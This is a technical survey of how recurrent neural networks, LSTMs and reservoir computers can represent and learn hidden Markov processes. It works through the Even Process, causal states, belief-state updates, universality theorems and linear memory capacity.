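# Recurrent networks and reservoir computers as learners of hidden Markov processes

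## Hidden Markov processes, causal states and recurrent networks

A hidden Markov process is a sequence of symbols that a system emits as it moves at random between states an observer cannot see. Hidden Markov models are standard tools in speech recognition, computational biology, epidemiology and finance. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and computes its new internal state from its previous state and the current symbol. If the sequence comes from a hidden Markov process, the network receives the symbols but not the system's states, and its task is to predict the next symbol.

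Hidden Markov processes are a fair test of a network because the best possible prediction can often be calculated. Nobody knows how predictable the next word of a newspaper is, so errors on newspaper text may come from a poor model or from unpredictability in the text itself. With a hidden Markov process whose probabilities are known, researchers can separate these two sources of error. Since 1989 they have used such processes to study whether recurrent networks recover the states required for optimal prediction, how close the networks come to the optimum, and how they trade memory for accuracy. They have studied the same questions in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks whose internal weights stay at random values.

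### The Even Process

*Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) defines a hidden Markov model by a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of symbols, and one matrix for each symbol. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a system in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j. These matrices add up to the transition matrix T, whose rows each sum to 1. The long-run share of time in each state is given by the row vector π that satisfies π = πT. To get the probability of a string, one multiplies π by the matrices of its symbols in order and adds up the entries of the result.

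The Even Process has two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1. In the diagram from *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2022), a system in state A emits 0 with probability 2/3 and stays in A, or emits 1 with probability 1/3 and moves to B. From B it always emits 1 and returns to A. So T⁽⁰⁾ has a single non-zero entry, 2/3 from A to A, and T⁽¹⁾ has two, 1/3 from A to B and 1 from B to A. The number of 1s between two successive 0s is always even because each 1 emitted on moving to B is followed by another on returning to A.

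The system leaves A for B on a third of its steps in A and never spends more than one step in B. It is therefore in B a third as often as in A, so π = (3/4, 1/4). The symbol 0 appears with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Someone who always guesses the same symbol is right half the time, and a count of single symbols would not distinguish the process from a fair coin.

Knowing the state makes prediction much more accurate. In state A the better guess is 0, which is right two times in three, and in state B the guess 1 is always right. The best possible accuracy is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75. The observer cannot see the state but can infer it by counting the 1s since the last 0. An even count (including zero) means A, and an odd count means B.

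The text beside Marzen and Crutchfield's diagram gives state A equal probabilities of emitting 0 and 1. With those values, the system would spend 2/3 of its time in A, and the best possible accuracy would be 2/3. Always guessing 1 would also be right 2/3 of the time, so a predictor with no memory would match the optimum. The values in the diagram avoid this problem.

Now suppose a predictor sees only the last few symbols. If it sees one symbol and that symbol is 0, the state is A and guessing 0 is right with probability 2/3. If the symbol is 1, the state is A or B with equal probability, so guessing 1 is right with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. Overall accuracy with one symbol is therefore 2/3.

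A second symbol does not improve this. After 01 the state is certainly B, which is a gain, but after 11 the odds are three to one for A and the next symbol is a coin toss. Weighting each case by its probability gives 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 2/3 again. The third symbol does help, because it splits the case 11 into 011, where the state is certainly A, and 111, where the odds are even and the guess 1 is right two times in three. The total is then 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 13/18. The pattern goes on in steps of two:

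| Past symbols available | Best accuracy | Shortfall from 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 = 0.500 | 1/4 |
| 1 or 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/12 |
| 3 or 4 | 13/18 = 0.722 | 1/36 |
| 5 or 6 | 20/27 = 0.741 | 1/108 |
| the whole past | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0 |

The shortfall drops to a third of its value with every two symbols added to the window, but it never reaches zero, because a window of all 1s leaves the state undetermined at any length. An endless past of 1s has probability zero, but Marzen and Crutchfield point out that it is enough to make the Even Process an infinite-order Markov process, meaning that no fixed number of past symbols suffices for optimal prediction. A score of 0.74 on this process therefore does not distinguish a network that has learned to count parity with occasional errors from one that has learned a five-symbol window perfectly.

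### Causal states and the ε-machine

The counting rule discards almost everything about the past without making predictions any less accurate. Causal states generalize this idea. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The Even Process has two causal states. Pasts with an even number of 1s since the last 0 correspond to A, and pasts with an odd number correspond to B.

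Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, show that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. Among all ways of sorting pasts that predict equally well, the causal states need the least memory, and any other way that needs equally little is the same sorting under different labels. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that any set of states that predicts as well as the causal states must be a refinement of them. It may split a causal state into pieces, but none of its own states may contain pasts from two causal states, apart from pasts of probability zero. A network can therefore have many more internal states than the process has causal states and still predict optimally, as long as it does not merge pasts from different causal states.

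Causal states are defined by the probabilities of sequences that a system produces on its own, not by the effects of intervening in it, so "causal" is too strong a word. Crutchfield and Young introduced the name in 1989. Shalizi, in the notebook page *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), prefers "predictive states" and counts at least six independent inventions of the idea. These include one by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s and a very general mathematical treatment by the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975. Peter Grassberger disputes the priority of the 1989 work, citing his own 1986 paper.

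Each new symbol extends the past, which produces transitions between causal states. These transitions are unifilar, meaning that the current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state. The Even Process model is unifilar because, from state A, a 0 always leads back to A and a 1 always leads to B. Computer scientists call a unifilar model a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton. "Deterministic" here means that the next state is fixed once the symbol is known, although the symbol itself is random.

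The ε-machine of a process is its smallest unifilar hidden Markov model, and the model's states are the causal states. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*, proved that a finite-state hidden Markov model is an ε-machine if it is unifilar, every state is reachable from every other, and any two states give different probabilities to some finite string. These conditions can be checked without examining infinite pasts. The Even Process model meets them, and its states A and B differ in the probability they give to the string 0, which only A can emit.

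Two numbers summarise an ε-machine, both based on Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a set of outcomes with probabilities p is the sum of −p log₂ p, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, and it measures the memory that optimal prediction requires. With state probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the Even Process has a statistical complexity of 0.811 bits. A predictor can use less memory if it accepts worse predictions, and the predictive rate–distortion curve shows the best possible trade-off between memory and accuracy.

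The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the whole past is known. Shannon showed that it is easy to calculate for a unifilar model, by averaging the entropy of the next symbol over the states. In state A of the Even Process, the choice between 2/3 and 1/3 has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and in state B there is no uncertainty. The entropy rate is therefore 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits per symbol, compared with an uncertainty of 1 bit per symbol for an observer who ignores the past.

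Excess entropy is the information that the whole past shares with the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that it cannot exceed the statistical complexity. In the Even Process the two are equal, because the future determines the present state just as the past does. The number of 1s before the next 0 is even if the process is in state A and odd if it is in state B. In other processes, optimal prediction requires holding more information in memory than it provides about the future.

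### Belief states

An observer who knows the model but joins the sequence midway has only a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. This distribution is the belief state (Jurgens and Crutchfield call it a mixed state). Write it as a row vector η with one entry per hidden state, and write **1** for a column of ones. The probability that the next symbol is x, and the new belief η′ after seeing x, are

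Pr(x | η) = η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The second line is Bayes's rule. For each state, the numerator is the total probability of all the ways the system could have emitted x and arrived at that state. Dividing by the denominator makes the results sum to 1.

In the Even Process the observer starts with η = (3/4, 1/4). If the first symbol is 1, the numerator is (1/4, 1/4), which rescales to a belief of (1/2, 1/2). A second 1 gives (1/2, 1/6), which rescales to the starting belief, (3/4, 1/4). The square of T⁽¹⁾ is one third of the identity matrix, so a pair of 1s leaves any belief unchanged. As long as the 1s continue, the observer's belief alternates between these two values and the state remains uncertain. The first 0 reveals the state and moves the belief to (1, 0). From then on the belief is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), because in a unifilar model an observer who knows the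 current state can determine the next one from the next symbol.

Of the four belief states, two occur only before the first 0, and the other two are the causal states. Jurgens and Crutchfield generalize these steps into a procedure that starts from π, applies the update for every possible symbol, merges duplicates, and repeats until no new belief states appear. If the original model is an ε-machine, removing the temporary belief states leaves that same ε-machine.

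### Why a finite model can need infinitely many causal states

If the model is not unifilar, the procedure may never stop. The usual example is the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which Travers and Crutchfield describe with two adjustable probabilities, both set to one half here. The model has two states, here called C and D. From C the system always emits 1, and either stays in C or moves to D with equal probability. From D it either emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and returns to C, again with equal probability. The model is not unifilar because a 1 emitted from C does not determine the next state.

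After a 0, the observer knows that the system is in C, but becomes uncertain again after the next symbol. If n 1s follow the 0, the system may have stayed in C throughout, or it may have crossed to D on any one of the n steps and stayed there. These n + 1 histories are equally probable. The observer's belief is therefore 1/(n + 1) for C and n/(n + 1) for D, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)). For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5. The values increase towards 1/2 and never repeat, so each run length corresponds to a different causal state, and the model has infinitely many causal states although it has only two hidden states.

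Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse this source with the two symbols exchanged. They show that only the count since the last event is worth remembering. They also explain why the small model cannot replace the large one. The small model generates the sequence correctly, but an observer of the symbols usually cannot be sure which state it is in.

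*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) puts the statistical complexity of the source at about 2.71 bits, whereas the entropy of the two hidden states is 1 bit. Shannon's formula also gives the wrong entropy rate when applied to the transitions of the two-state model, yielding 1 bit per symbol instead of the roughly 0.68 obtained by averaging over the true causal states.

No finite unifilar model reproduces this source exactly, which is a practical problem for methods that infer automata from data. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fits it with unifilar models of one to five states and expects the estimated complexity to keep rising as the data series grows.

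The Simple Nonunifilar Source is a mild case because it has only countably many causal states. According to Jurgens and Crutchfield, a nonunifilar model typically has uncountably many belief states. A small model named mess3 is a recurring example in this literature, and *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) uses it as a hard test for recovering causal states from data alone.

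Even when a process has infinitely many causal states, a belief state can describe each one with a few numbers. With two hidden states, a belief has one free number, so all the causal states of the Simple Nonunifilar Source lie on a line segment between "certainly C" and "certainly D". With three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle. A device with finitely many distinct states cannot track such a belief exactly, but a network whose internal state consists of real numbers might. This is one reason later researchers looked for the geometry of beliefs inside networks, whereas earlier researchers had looked for a few discrete clusters.

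### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and reservoir computers

A simple recurrent network has a state hₜ, which is a list of numbers, one for each node. On reading the symbol xₜ it computes

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + v xₜ + b)

The matrix W holds the weights between nodes, v holds the weights from the input to the nodes, and b holds constant offsets. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A separate function, the readout, turns the state into a prediction. For binary sequences a common choice is logistic regression:

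Pr(next symbol is 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hₜ + w₀)))

Training here adjusts W, v and b as well as the readout weights w and w₀. It usually aims to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the observed symbols. On fresh data from the process, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood per symbol) cannot fall below the entropy rate, which is 0.689 bits per symbol for the Even Process.

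The simple network is hard to train when the relevant symbol lies far back. The training signal has to pass backwards through every intervening tanh and tends to vanish on the way. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a recurrent network with a second internal list, the cell cₜ, that avoids this squeezing:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ cₜ

The sign ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The candidate gₜ is new content computed from the input. At each step, the network computes the gates fₜ, iₜ and oₜ, which are numbers between 0 and 1, from the current symbol and its previous state hₜ₋₁. The gates control, respectively, how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to write, and how much of the cell to pass on to the readout. (Many versions apply tanh to cₜ before multiplying it by oₜ.) Training adjusts the readout and the weights behind the gates and the candidate. According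 to Marzen and Crutchfield, simple recurrent networks could in principle do everything LSTMs can, but LSTMs have the advantage of reaching good results without elaborate tuning.

A reservoir computer uses the same update equation as the simple recurrent network, but the experimenter draws W, v and b at random and rescales W instead of training them. Training fits only the readout weights w and w₀, so it reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the network's states. If the scale of W is small, the effects of past inputs fade quickly. If it is large, the dynamics may become chaotic, and the network's state then depends on its starting state as well as its inputs. Reservoir designers generally want the echo state property, which means that the influence of the starting state dies out and the network's state depends only on its inputs. Marzen and Crutchfield set W near the boundary with chaos,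 where researchers conjecture that memory is greatest.

These update equations have the same outward form as the belief update, in that the new state is a function of only the old state and the current symbol. This resemblance matters partly because of a result that Shalizi and Shalizi (2004) state in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*. If a summary of the past can be updated in this way and holds all the information that the past contains about the next symbol, it also holds all the information that the past contains about the entire future.

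Recurrent networks are trained only to predict the next symbol, but if a network's state supports exactly optimal probabilities for the next symbol after every past, that state is sufficient for predicting the whole future, and therefore refines the causal states by Shalizi and Crutchfield's lemma. The argument requires exact optimality, which real networks only approach. It also establishes that the state contains this information, but not that a researcher or a linear readout could easily extract it.

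Probabilities are a stricter standard here than accuracy. In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the chance of a 0 is always below one half, so the best guess is 1 after every past. A predictor that always predicts 1 therefore achieves the best possible accuracy, 75 per cent, without recovering any of the infinitely many causal states. Only a score based on probabilities reveals this failure, because the predictor's uncertainty is 0.81 bits per symbol, while 0.68 is attainable. Accuracy is informative for the Even Process, where the best guess changes with the state.

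Three questions about networks and hidden Markov processes are easy to run together, and they call for different evidence.

- Can a network represent the states? This asks whether suitable weights exist, and one answers it by proof or by construction. For the Even Process a single node is enough. The existence of good weights does not mean that training will find them.
- Does a trained network predict optimally? This takes a comparison of its predictions with the calculated optimum. As the five-symbol window shows, a network can come within one percentage point of that optimum without having the states.
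- Does its internal state match the causal or belief states? For this a researcher has to open the network and compare hₜ with the states of the process. The match may be good even where predictions are poor, since an untrained reservoir can carry the right distinctions in a form that its readout cannot use.

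## Theorems on which processes recurrent networks can represent

With suitable weights, a recurrent network can exactly track the causal state of any process that has a finite ε-machine. An observer who reads symbols and follows the arrows of an ε-machine is running a Moore machine, which has finitely many states, updates its state on each input symbol and has a fixed output for each state. Here the output is the set of probabilities for the next symbol. Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers*, treat it as well known that recurrent networks can implement any Moore machine.

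*An Attractor-Based Complexity Measurement for Boolean Recurrent Neural Networks* builds the network from neurons that are either on or off. A "letter cell" comes on when its symbol arrives, a "state cell" marks the automaton's current state, and exactly one cell of each kind is on at each step. A network of n on-off neurons has only 2ⁿ joint states, so it can do no more than a finite machine and cannot represent the infinitely many causal states of the Simple Nonunifilar Source.

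Neurons with graded outputs also work. Siegelmann (1996) proved that a network is at least as powerful as a finite automaton if its neurons apply any function that approaches different limits as its input goes to −∞ and +∞, as tanh does (−1 and 1). Horne and Hush (1996) showed that a machine with m states needs at most on the order of √m threshold neurons, or on the order of m if each neuron may receive only two inputs. The ε-machines in most experiments have a handful of states, so network size is rarely an obstacle.

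Networks with real-valued states and no noise can do much more. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that a network with rational weights can simulate a Turing machine, and Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved a universality result for networks that use the ordinary sigmoid function. These constructions store unlimited information in the digits of a state, which even slight noise would destroy. Casey's theorem, also from 1996, concerns networks that must work despite noise.

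### One node for the Even Process

Marzen and Crutchfield give a network with a single node that tracks the Even Process:

h′ = x(1 − h)

Here h is the old state, x is the symbol and h′ is the new state. The symbol 0 sets the state to 0, which stands for causal state A. The symbol 1 flips the state between 0 and 1, which keeps the parity count. In the logistic readout, w₀ = ln 2 gives the symbol 0 a probability of 2/3 when h = 0, and w = −10 brings that probability below one in ten thousand when h = 1. The correct probability when h = 1 is zero, which a logistic function can approach but not reach.

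This network does not have the echo state property, which must hold for every possible input, however rare. If one copy of the network starts at 0, another starts at 1, and both receive an endless run of 1s, both flip at every step and stay at distance 1 forever. On data from the Even Process the failure hardly matters, because the first 0 puts both copies in the same state. The probability that 20 successive symbols contain no 0 is 3⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

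The formula multiplies x by h, which the simple recurrent network of the previous section cannot do directly. A single tanh node can still do the same job:

h′ = tanh(−w h + 2w x − 2w)

On input 1, the update reduces to tanh(−w h), which reverses the sign of the state. On input 0, the state becomes strongly negative. With w = 2, from the first 0 onward, the state is always below −0.957 when the process is in A and above 0.957 when it is in B, however long the run of 1s.

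When w is below 1, each input of 1 still reverses the state's sign but shrinks the state by at least the factor w, so a long run of 1s drives it to zero and the parity is lost. The node can hold parity only when w exceeds 1, and it loses the echo state property at the same threshold. Requiring that property for all inputs therefore rules out the weights that solve this problem.

Marzen and Crutchfield state that a one-node LSTM can also do this. One way is to keep the forget gate shut and the input gate open, so that the cell contains only the new symbol. The output gate opens when the previous state was 0 and closes when it was 1, so multiplying the cell by the gate gives x(1 − h). In their tests, however, trained LSTMs with many more nodes still fell slightly short of the optimum.

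Their second example, the Neven Process, has three states. From A, a 1 leads to B and a 0 leads to C, and both B and C lead back to A. Their network has one node per state:

h′_A = 1 − h_A, h′_B = x h_A, h′_C = (1 − x) h_A

This works if the network starts in the right state. But the first equation does not contain x, so node A alternates between on and off whatever the input. A network that starts in the wrong phase therefore stays wrong forever, even though an observer who sees a 1 directly after a 0 could correct the mistake by inferring that the process is in B. The Even Process network, by contrast, returns to the correct state at every 0. A proof that suitable weights exist may thus assume a starting state that a predictor joining the sequence midway would first have to infer.

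### What the universality theorems assume

Universality theorems cover a much wider class of targets than finite machines. Doya argued in 1993 that recurrent networks can approximate any dynamical system, since feedforward networks can approximate any continuous function, including the one that maps a system's current state to its next. Funahashi and Nakamura proved a continuous-time version in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*. Their networks reproduce any trajectory of finite duration, given some hidden units and appropriate initial conditions.

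The restriction to finite time matters because errors build up. Suppose the network's update differs from the target's by at most δ at each step, and the target's update can stretch differences by a factor L. After T steps, the error may be as large as δ(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹), which is about 138,000δ when L = 1.1 and T = 100. If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds δ/(1 − L), and the approximation holds for all time.

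Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, use this second case. An echo state network is a reservoir computer with the update equation of the simple recurrent network and a linear readout. They consider all rules that compute an output from the inputs so far and have fading memory, which means that two input histories give nearly the same output if they are close in the recent past, even if they differ greatly in the distant past. They prove that, when the inputs are bounded, for any such rule and any tolerance, some echo state network stays within that tolerance of the rule's output on every input sequence and at all times.

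The proof first approximates the target by a system that updates its state by multiplying it by one polynomial in the input and adding another. The polynomials' coefficients are small enough that differences between states always shrink. A feedforward network then approximates this system's one-step update, and by the error bound above, the two stay close forever.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of nodes. It also does not guarantee that the approximating network has the echo state property, a gap that *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (2020) closed. Grigoryeva and Ortega note that their theorem does not fully explain why reservoirs with random weights work so well, since it only shows that good weights exist.

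The complexity of a process also doesn't determine whether the theorem applies to it. Optimal prediction of the Even Process does not have fading memory. For every n, a past that ends in a 0 followed by n ones shares its last n symbols with a past that ends in a 0 followed by n + 1 ones. Yet the next symbol is 0 with probability 2/3 after one of these pasts and is never 0 after the other. When n is large, a predictor with fading memory must give nearly the same probability for both, so it must be wrong by almost 1/3 on at least one.

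The Simple Nonunifilar Source has infinitely many causal states, but it does have fading memory. Its probability of emitting a 0 next approaches 1/2 as a run of 1s grows, and pasts that share their last m symbols give probabilities within 1/(2(m + 1)) of each other. This memory fades slowly, but Grigoryeva and Ortega show that for bounded inputs the definition of fading memory does not require any particular rate. Their theorem therefore covers this source, but not the two-state Even Process.

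Gonon and Ortega (2018), in *Reservoir Computing Universality With Stochastic Inputs*, cover both by changing the measure of error. They fix the random process that supplies the inputs and measure the error on average over that process instead of in the worst case. The target only has to be measurable, a very weak technical condition, and have a finite average size, measured by its p-th moment for the chosen p ≥ 1. It does not need fading memory. For any tolerance, some echo state network with the echo state property has a smaller average error. Optimal next-symbol prediction meets these conditions for every stationary hidden Markov process, unifilar or not, because a probability lies between 0 and 1.

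Their proof explains how this is possible for the Even Process. They first replace the target by its best estimate from the last K + 1 inputs, which comes as close as desired on average as K grows. A feedforward network approximates this estimate. They then arrange the reservoir as a chain of delays that passes each input along for K steps and drops it. The resulting network is a window on the recent past. For the Even Process, such a window is perfect whenever it contains a 0 and uninformed about the parity otherwise:

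| Symbols in the window | Chance that all are 1s | Average error in the probability of a 0 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.0010 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.000017 | 0.0000042 | 0.5 |

The average error vanishes, although the worst-case error never shrinks. The figures in the table also depend on the process. If state A emitted a 1 with probability 0.99 instead of 1/3, a window of 20 symbols would contain only 1s about 90 per cent of the time. The one-node network would still track parity exactly, because the rule for tracking it would not change. Gonon and Ortega's theorem would still apply, but the window would have to be far longer.

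In both theorems the network may depend on the target, but in practice one reservoir has to serve many targets. Yasumoto and Tanaka (2024), in *Universality of reservoir systems with recurrent neural networks*, show that, for a certain class of dynamical systems and a given tolerance, a single reservoir can approximate every member of the class when only its linear readout is changed. They construct this reservoir by joining networks in parallel, so their result does not explain why randomly drawn weights perform well.

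### Why a contracting network forgets

A network is contracting if there is a number c below 1 such that any two states, after reading the same symbol, are at most c times as far apart as before. If two histories end in the same m symbols, each of those symbols multiplies the distance between the network's two states by at most c, so together they multiply it by at most cᵐ. With N tanh nodes, each between −1 and 1, no two states are more than 2√N apart, so the final distance is at most 2√N cᵐ.

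Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that a contracting network has both the echo state property and fading memory. A tanh network has both properties if the largest singular value of the matrix W is below 1, because W then shrinks the distance between any two states, and tanh, whose slope is at most 1, cannot increase it. Other researchers have found weaker sufficient conditions.

The bound limits how well a readout can distinguish histories. Suppose a contracting network has 100 nodes and c = 0.9. After 100 shared symbols, two histories lead to states at most 0.0005 apart. If the shared symbols are all 1s and the histories differ in parity, the correct probabilities of a 0 are 2/3 and 0. A logistic readout can produce that difference only if its weight vector is at least about 5,000 long. This minimum length grows tenfold with every 22 additional 1s, so no fixed readout works for all run lengths.

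Paaßen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for finite machines with an example. Their machine accepts exactly the words that consist of an a followed by any number of b's, so it must output 0 for a word of T b's and 1 for an a followed by T − 1 b's. In a contracting reservoir, repeated b's drive every state towards the same fixed point, so the states after these two words become arbitrarily close as T grows. Any continuous readout therefore gives the two words nearly equal outputs when T is large, and the reservoir gets at least one of them wrong.

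The universality theorems still hold because they guarantee something different. Gonon and Ortega's theorem provides a new, usually larger network for each error tolerance, and it allows errors on sufficiently rare inputs. Paaßen and colleagues require one network to be correct on words of every length, and they note that a suitable contracting reservoir can exist for any finite set of words. In practice, prediction accuracy depends on how often the process produces a long stretch that leaves the state uncertain. The ordinary Even Process rarely does, so a reservoir that cannot represent it can still predict it well.

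The theorem also does not cover reservoirs that are not contracting. Paaßen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether reservoirs near the boundary with chaos, like those of Marzen and Crutchfield, can do more. The single tanh node with w = 2 shows that a network outside the contracting range can solve one particular problem, but its weights were chosen for that problem. Paaßen and colleagues instead gave the reservoir an external memory and trained a classifier to decide when the network should store its current state or return to a stored one. Returning to an old state breaks the echo state property in a controlled way, and if the reservoir separates short inputs well enough, the extended network can implement any Moore machine. Parity has remained a difficult test case for modern linear recurrent models.

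### Clusters before training

The same contraction produces orderly structure in a network that nobody has trained. The clearest example is a single linear node:

h′ = h/3 + 2x/3

The state always lies between 0 and 1. It lies in the lower third of that range if the latest symbol was 0 and in the upper third if it was 1. The symbol before that determines whether the state lies in the lower or upper part of that third, each a ninth of the full range, and so on. The possible states form the Cantor set, the standard example of a fractal, with nested clusters of states that share their latest symbols. A tanh network with small random weights behaves similarly because each symbol applies its own shrinking map to all the states. The clusters may overlap if the maps don't shrink the states enough to leave gaps.

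Kolen drew attention in the 1990s to such clusters in networks with random weights. Hammer and Tiňo developed the theory in 2003. According to Paaßen and colleagues, they showed that a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols, can approximate any contracting recurrent system as closely as desired. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004) called the tendency to form these clusters a Markovian bias of the architecture. When the initial weights are small, the clusters correspond to useful contexts for prediction even before training, so Tiňo and colleagues argued that researchers should compare a trained network with predictors extracted from the same network before training.

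An untrained network can appear to have learned the Even Process, because clusters defined by the last five symbols are enough to come within one percentage point of the best accuracy. A researcher who extracted an automaton from these clusters might credit training with structure that came from the random weights.

The linear node places the pasts 0 and 011 at least 5/9 apart, although both lead to causal state A. It places a 0 followed by eight 1s within 1/6,561 of a 0 followed by nine 1s, although these lead to different causal states. Training on the Even Process should move the second pair farther apart and may bring the first pair together, whereas simple clustering by recent symbols does neither.

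In exact arithmetic, the base-three digits of the linear node's state h record the entire past. The states that belong to A and B form alternating bands, which contraction crowds together towards h = 1, where no continuous readout can separate them all. A researcher who asks only whether the state contains the causal state would have to answer yes for this node, which is a further reason to include an untrained control and to limit the power of the readout.

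### Multiplying the state by the input

For a process that is not unifilar, the network has to follow a belief state, because the hidden state stays random even when all the symbols are known. Desbouvries, Petetin and Salaün (2022), in *Expressivity of Hidden Markov Chains vs. Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat hidden Markov chains and recurrent networks as special cases of one generative model and make this randomness the main difference between them. In a hidden Markov chain the internal state moves at random and independently of the observed symbols, while in a recurrent network the previous state and the observation determine the next state. A belief state is like the recurrent network's state in this respect, because the symbols determine it completely.

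The belief update multiplies the old belief η by T⁽ˣ⁾ and then divides by the sum of the entries. In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, let b be the probability that the system is in state D. A 0 sets b to 0, and a 1 changes it to

b′ = 1/(2 − b)

Tracking the odds r = b/(1 − b) instead of b removes the division. The odds obey r′ = x(r + 1), so they equal the number of 1s since the last 0. This rule closely resembles the Even Process network's update, x(1 − h), but r can grow without limit.

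In both rules the symbol multiplies the state. The simple recurrent network is additive: before the tanh, the symbol shifts every state by the same vector, v x. A second-order network contains products instead:

h′ᵢ = Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ xₖ

Here xₖ is 1 if the current symbol is the k-th in the alphabet and 0 otherwise, so the symbol selects which matrix acts on the state. If those matrices are the T⁽ˣ⁾, the network performs every step of the belief update except the division.

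A linear second-order network of this kind is a weighted automaton. It has a starting vector, one matrix for each symbol and a final vector, and it assigns a number to a string by multiplying the starting vector by the matrix for each symbol in turn and then by the final vector. The formula for the probability of a string under a hidden Markov model is a special case, with π as the starting vector and a column of ones as the final vector. Rabusseau, Li and Precup proved in 2019 that linear second-order networks and weighted automata can express the same functions of symbol sequences.

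The division prevents numerical underflow. Without it, the entries of the vector add up to the probability of the whole string so far. For the Even Process, that probability shrinks by a factor of about 2^0.689 per symbol on average, and after 1,000 symbols it is typically near 10⁻²⁰⁷. A readout could recover the prediction from the ratio of two such numbers, but single-precision arithmetic would have rounded both to zero long before then.

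Additive networks can imitate the multiplication if they have extra nodes. The network needs one node for each pair of a hidden state and a symbol and, in place of tanh, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The node for state j and symbol k receives the j-th entry of the old vector times T⁽ᵏ⁾, minus 1 if the current symbol is not k. None of these entries exceeds 1, so the nodes for all other symbols become zero, and the nodes for the current symbol contain exactly the product that the update requires. Four nodes are enough for the Simple Nonunifilar Source if the division is again left out.

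Grigoryeva and Ortega's proof similarly uses an additive network to approximate a system in which the input multiplies the state. The advantage of second-order networks is therefore more in compactness, and perhaps ease of training, than in what they can represent. LSTMs fall between additive and second-order networks. Their gates depend on the current symbol and multiply the cell state entry by entry, whereas the belief update multiplies the belief by a full matrix, which can also move probability from one hidden state to another.

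## Exact results on memory and prediction in linear networks

Without its tanh and its constant offsets, the simple recurrent network becomes a linear network:

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + v xₜ

A linear network with a linear readout is weaker than the networks of the previous section, but one can calculate, without training or simulating it, how well it remembers and predicts. In these calculations, symbols are represented as numbers standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and success is measured by squared correlation rather than accuracy or log-likelihood.

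### Memory capacity and predictive capacity

The memory function m(k) measures how well a linear readout can recover the symbol from k steps ago. One finds the weighted sum of the nodes that best estimates xₜ₋ₖ and squares its correlation with the true value, so m(k) is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 if the nodes carry no linear trace of the symbol. Negative values of k refer to future symbols. If pₖ lists the covariances between xₜ₋ₖ and the nodes, and C is the covariance matrix of the nodes, then

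m(k) = pₖᵀ C⁻¹ pₖ

Memory capacity (MC) is the sum of this function over the symbols already read, and predictive capacity (PC) is its sum over the symbols still to come:

MC = m(0) + m(1) + m(2) + …

PC = m(−1) + m(−2) + …

Herbert Jaeger introduced memory capacity in 2001 to assess echo state networks. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, added predictive capacity because much of the existing theory concerned memorising white noise, where memory does not help prediction. Both measures are sums over many lags, so very different networks can have the same total. For example, a memory capacity of 5 may come from perfect recovery of the last five symbols or from a squared correlation of 0.05 with each of the last hundred.

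### Bounds from the number of nodes

Jaeger showed that when the inputs are independent of each other, memory capacity cannot exceed the number of nodes N. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, derive this from a more general bound. One can replace the nodes with N uncorrelated combinations of them, each with variance 1, without changing what a linear readout can do. Because independent inputs are also uncorrelated, the squared correlations between one such combination and all the past inputs add up to at most 1, as the squared coordinates of a unit vector do. The total for all N combinations is therefore at most N. The argument requires only that the readout be linear, so it also covers nonlinear networks. Predictive capacity is zero in this setting because future inputs are independent of past ones.

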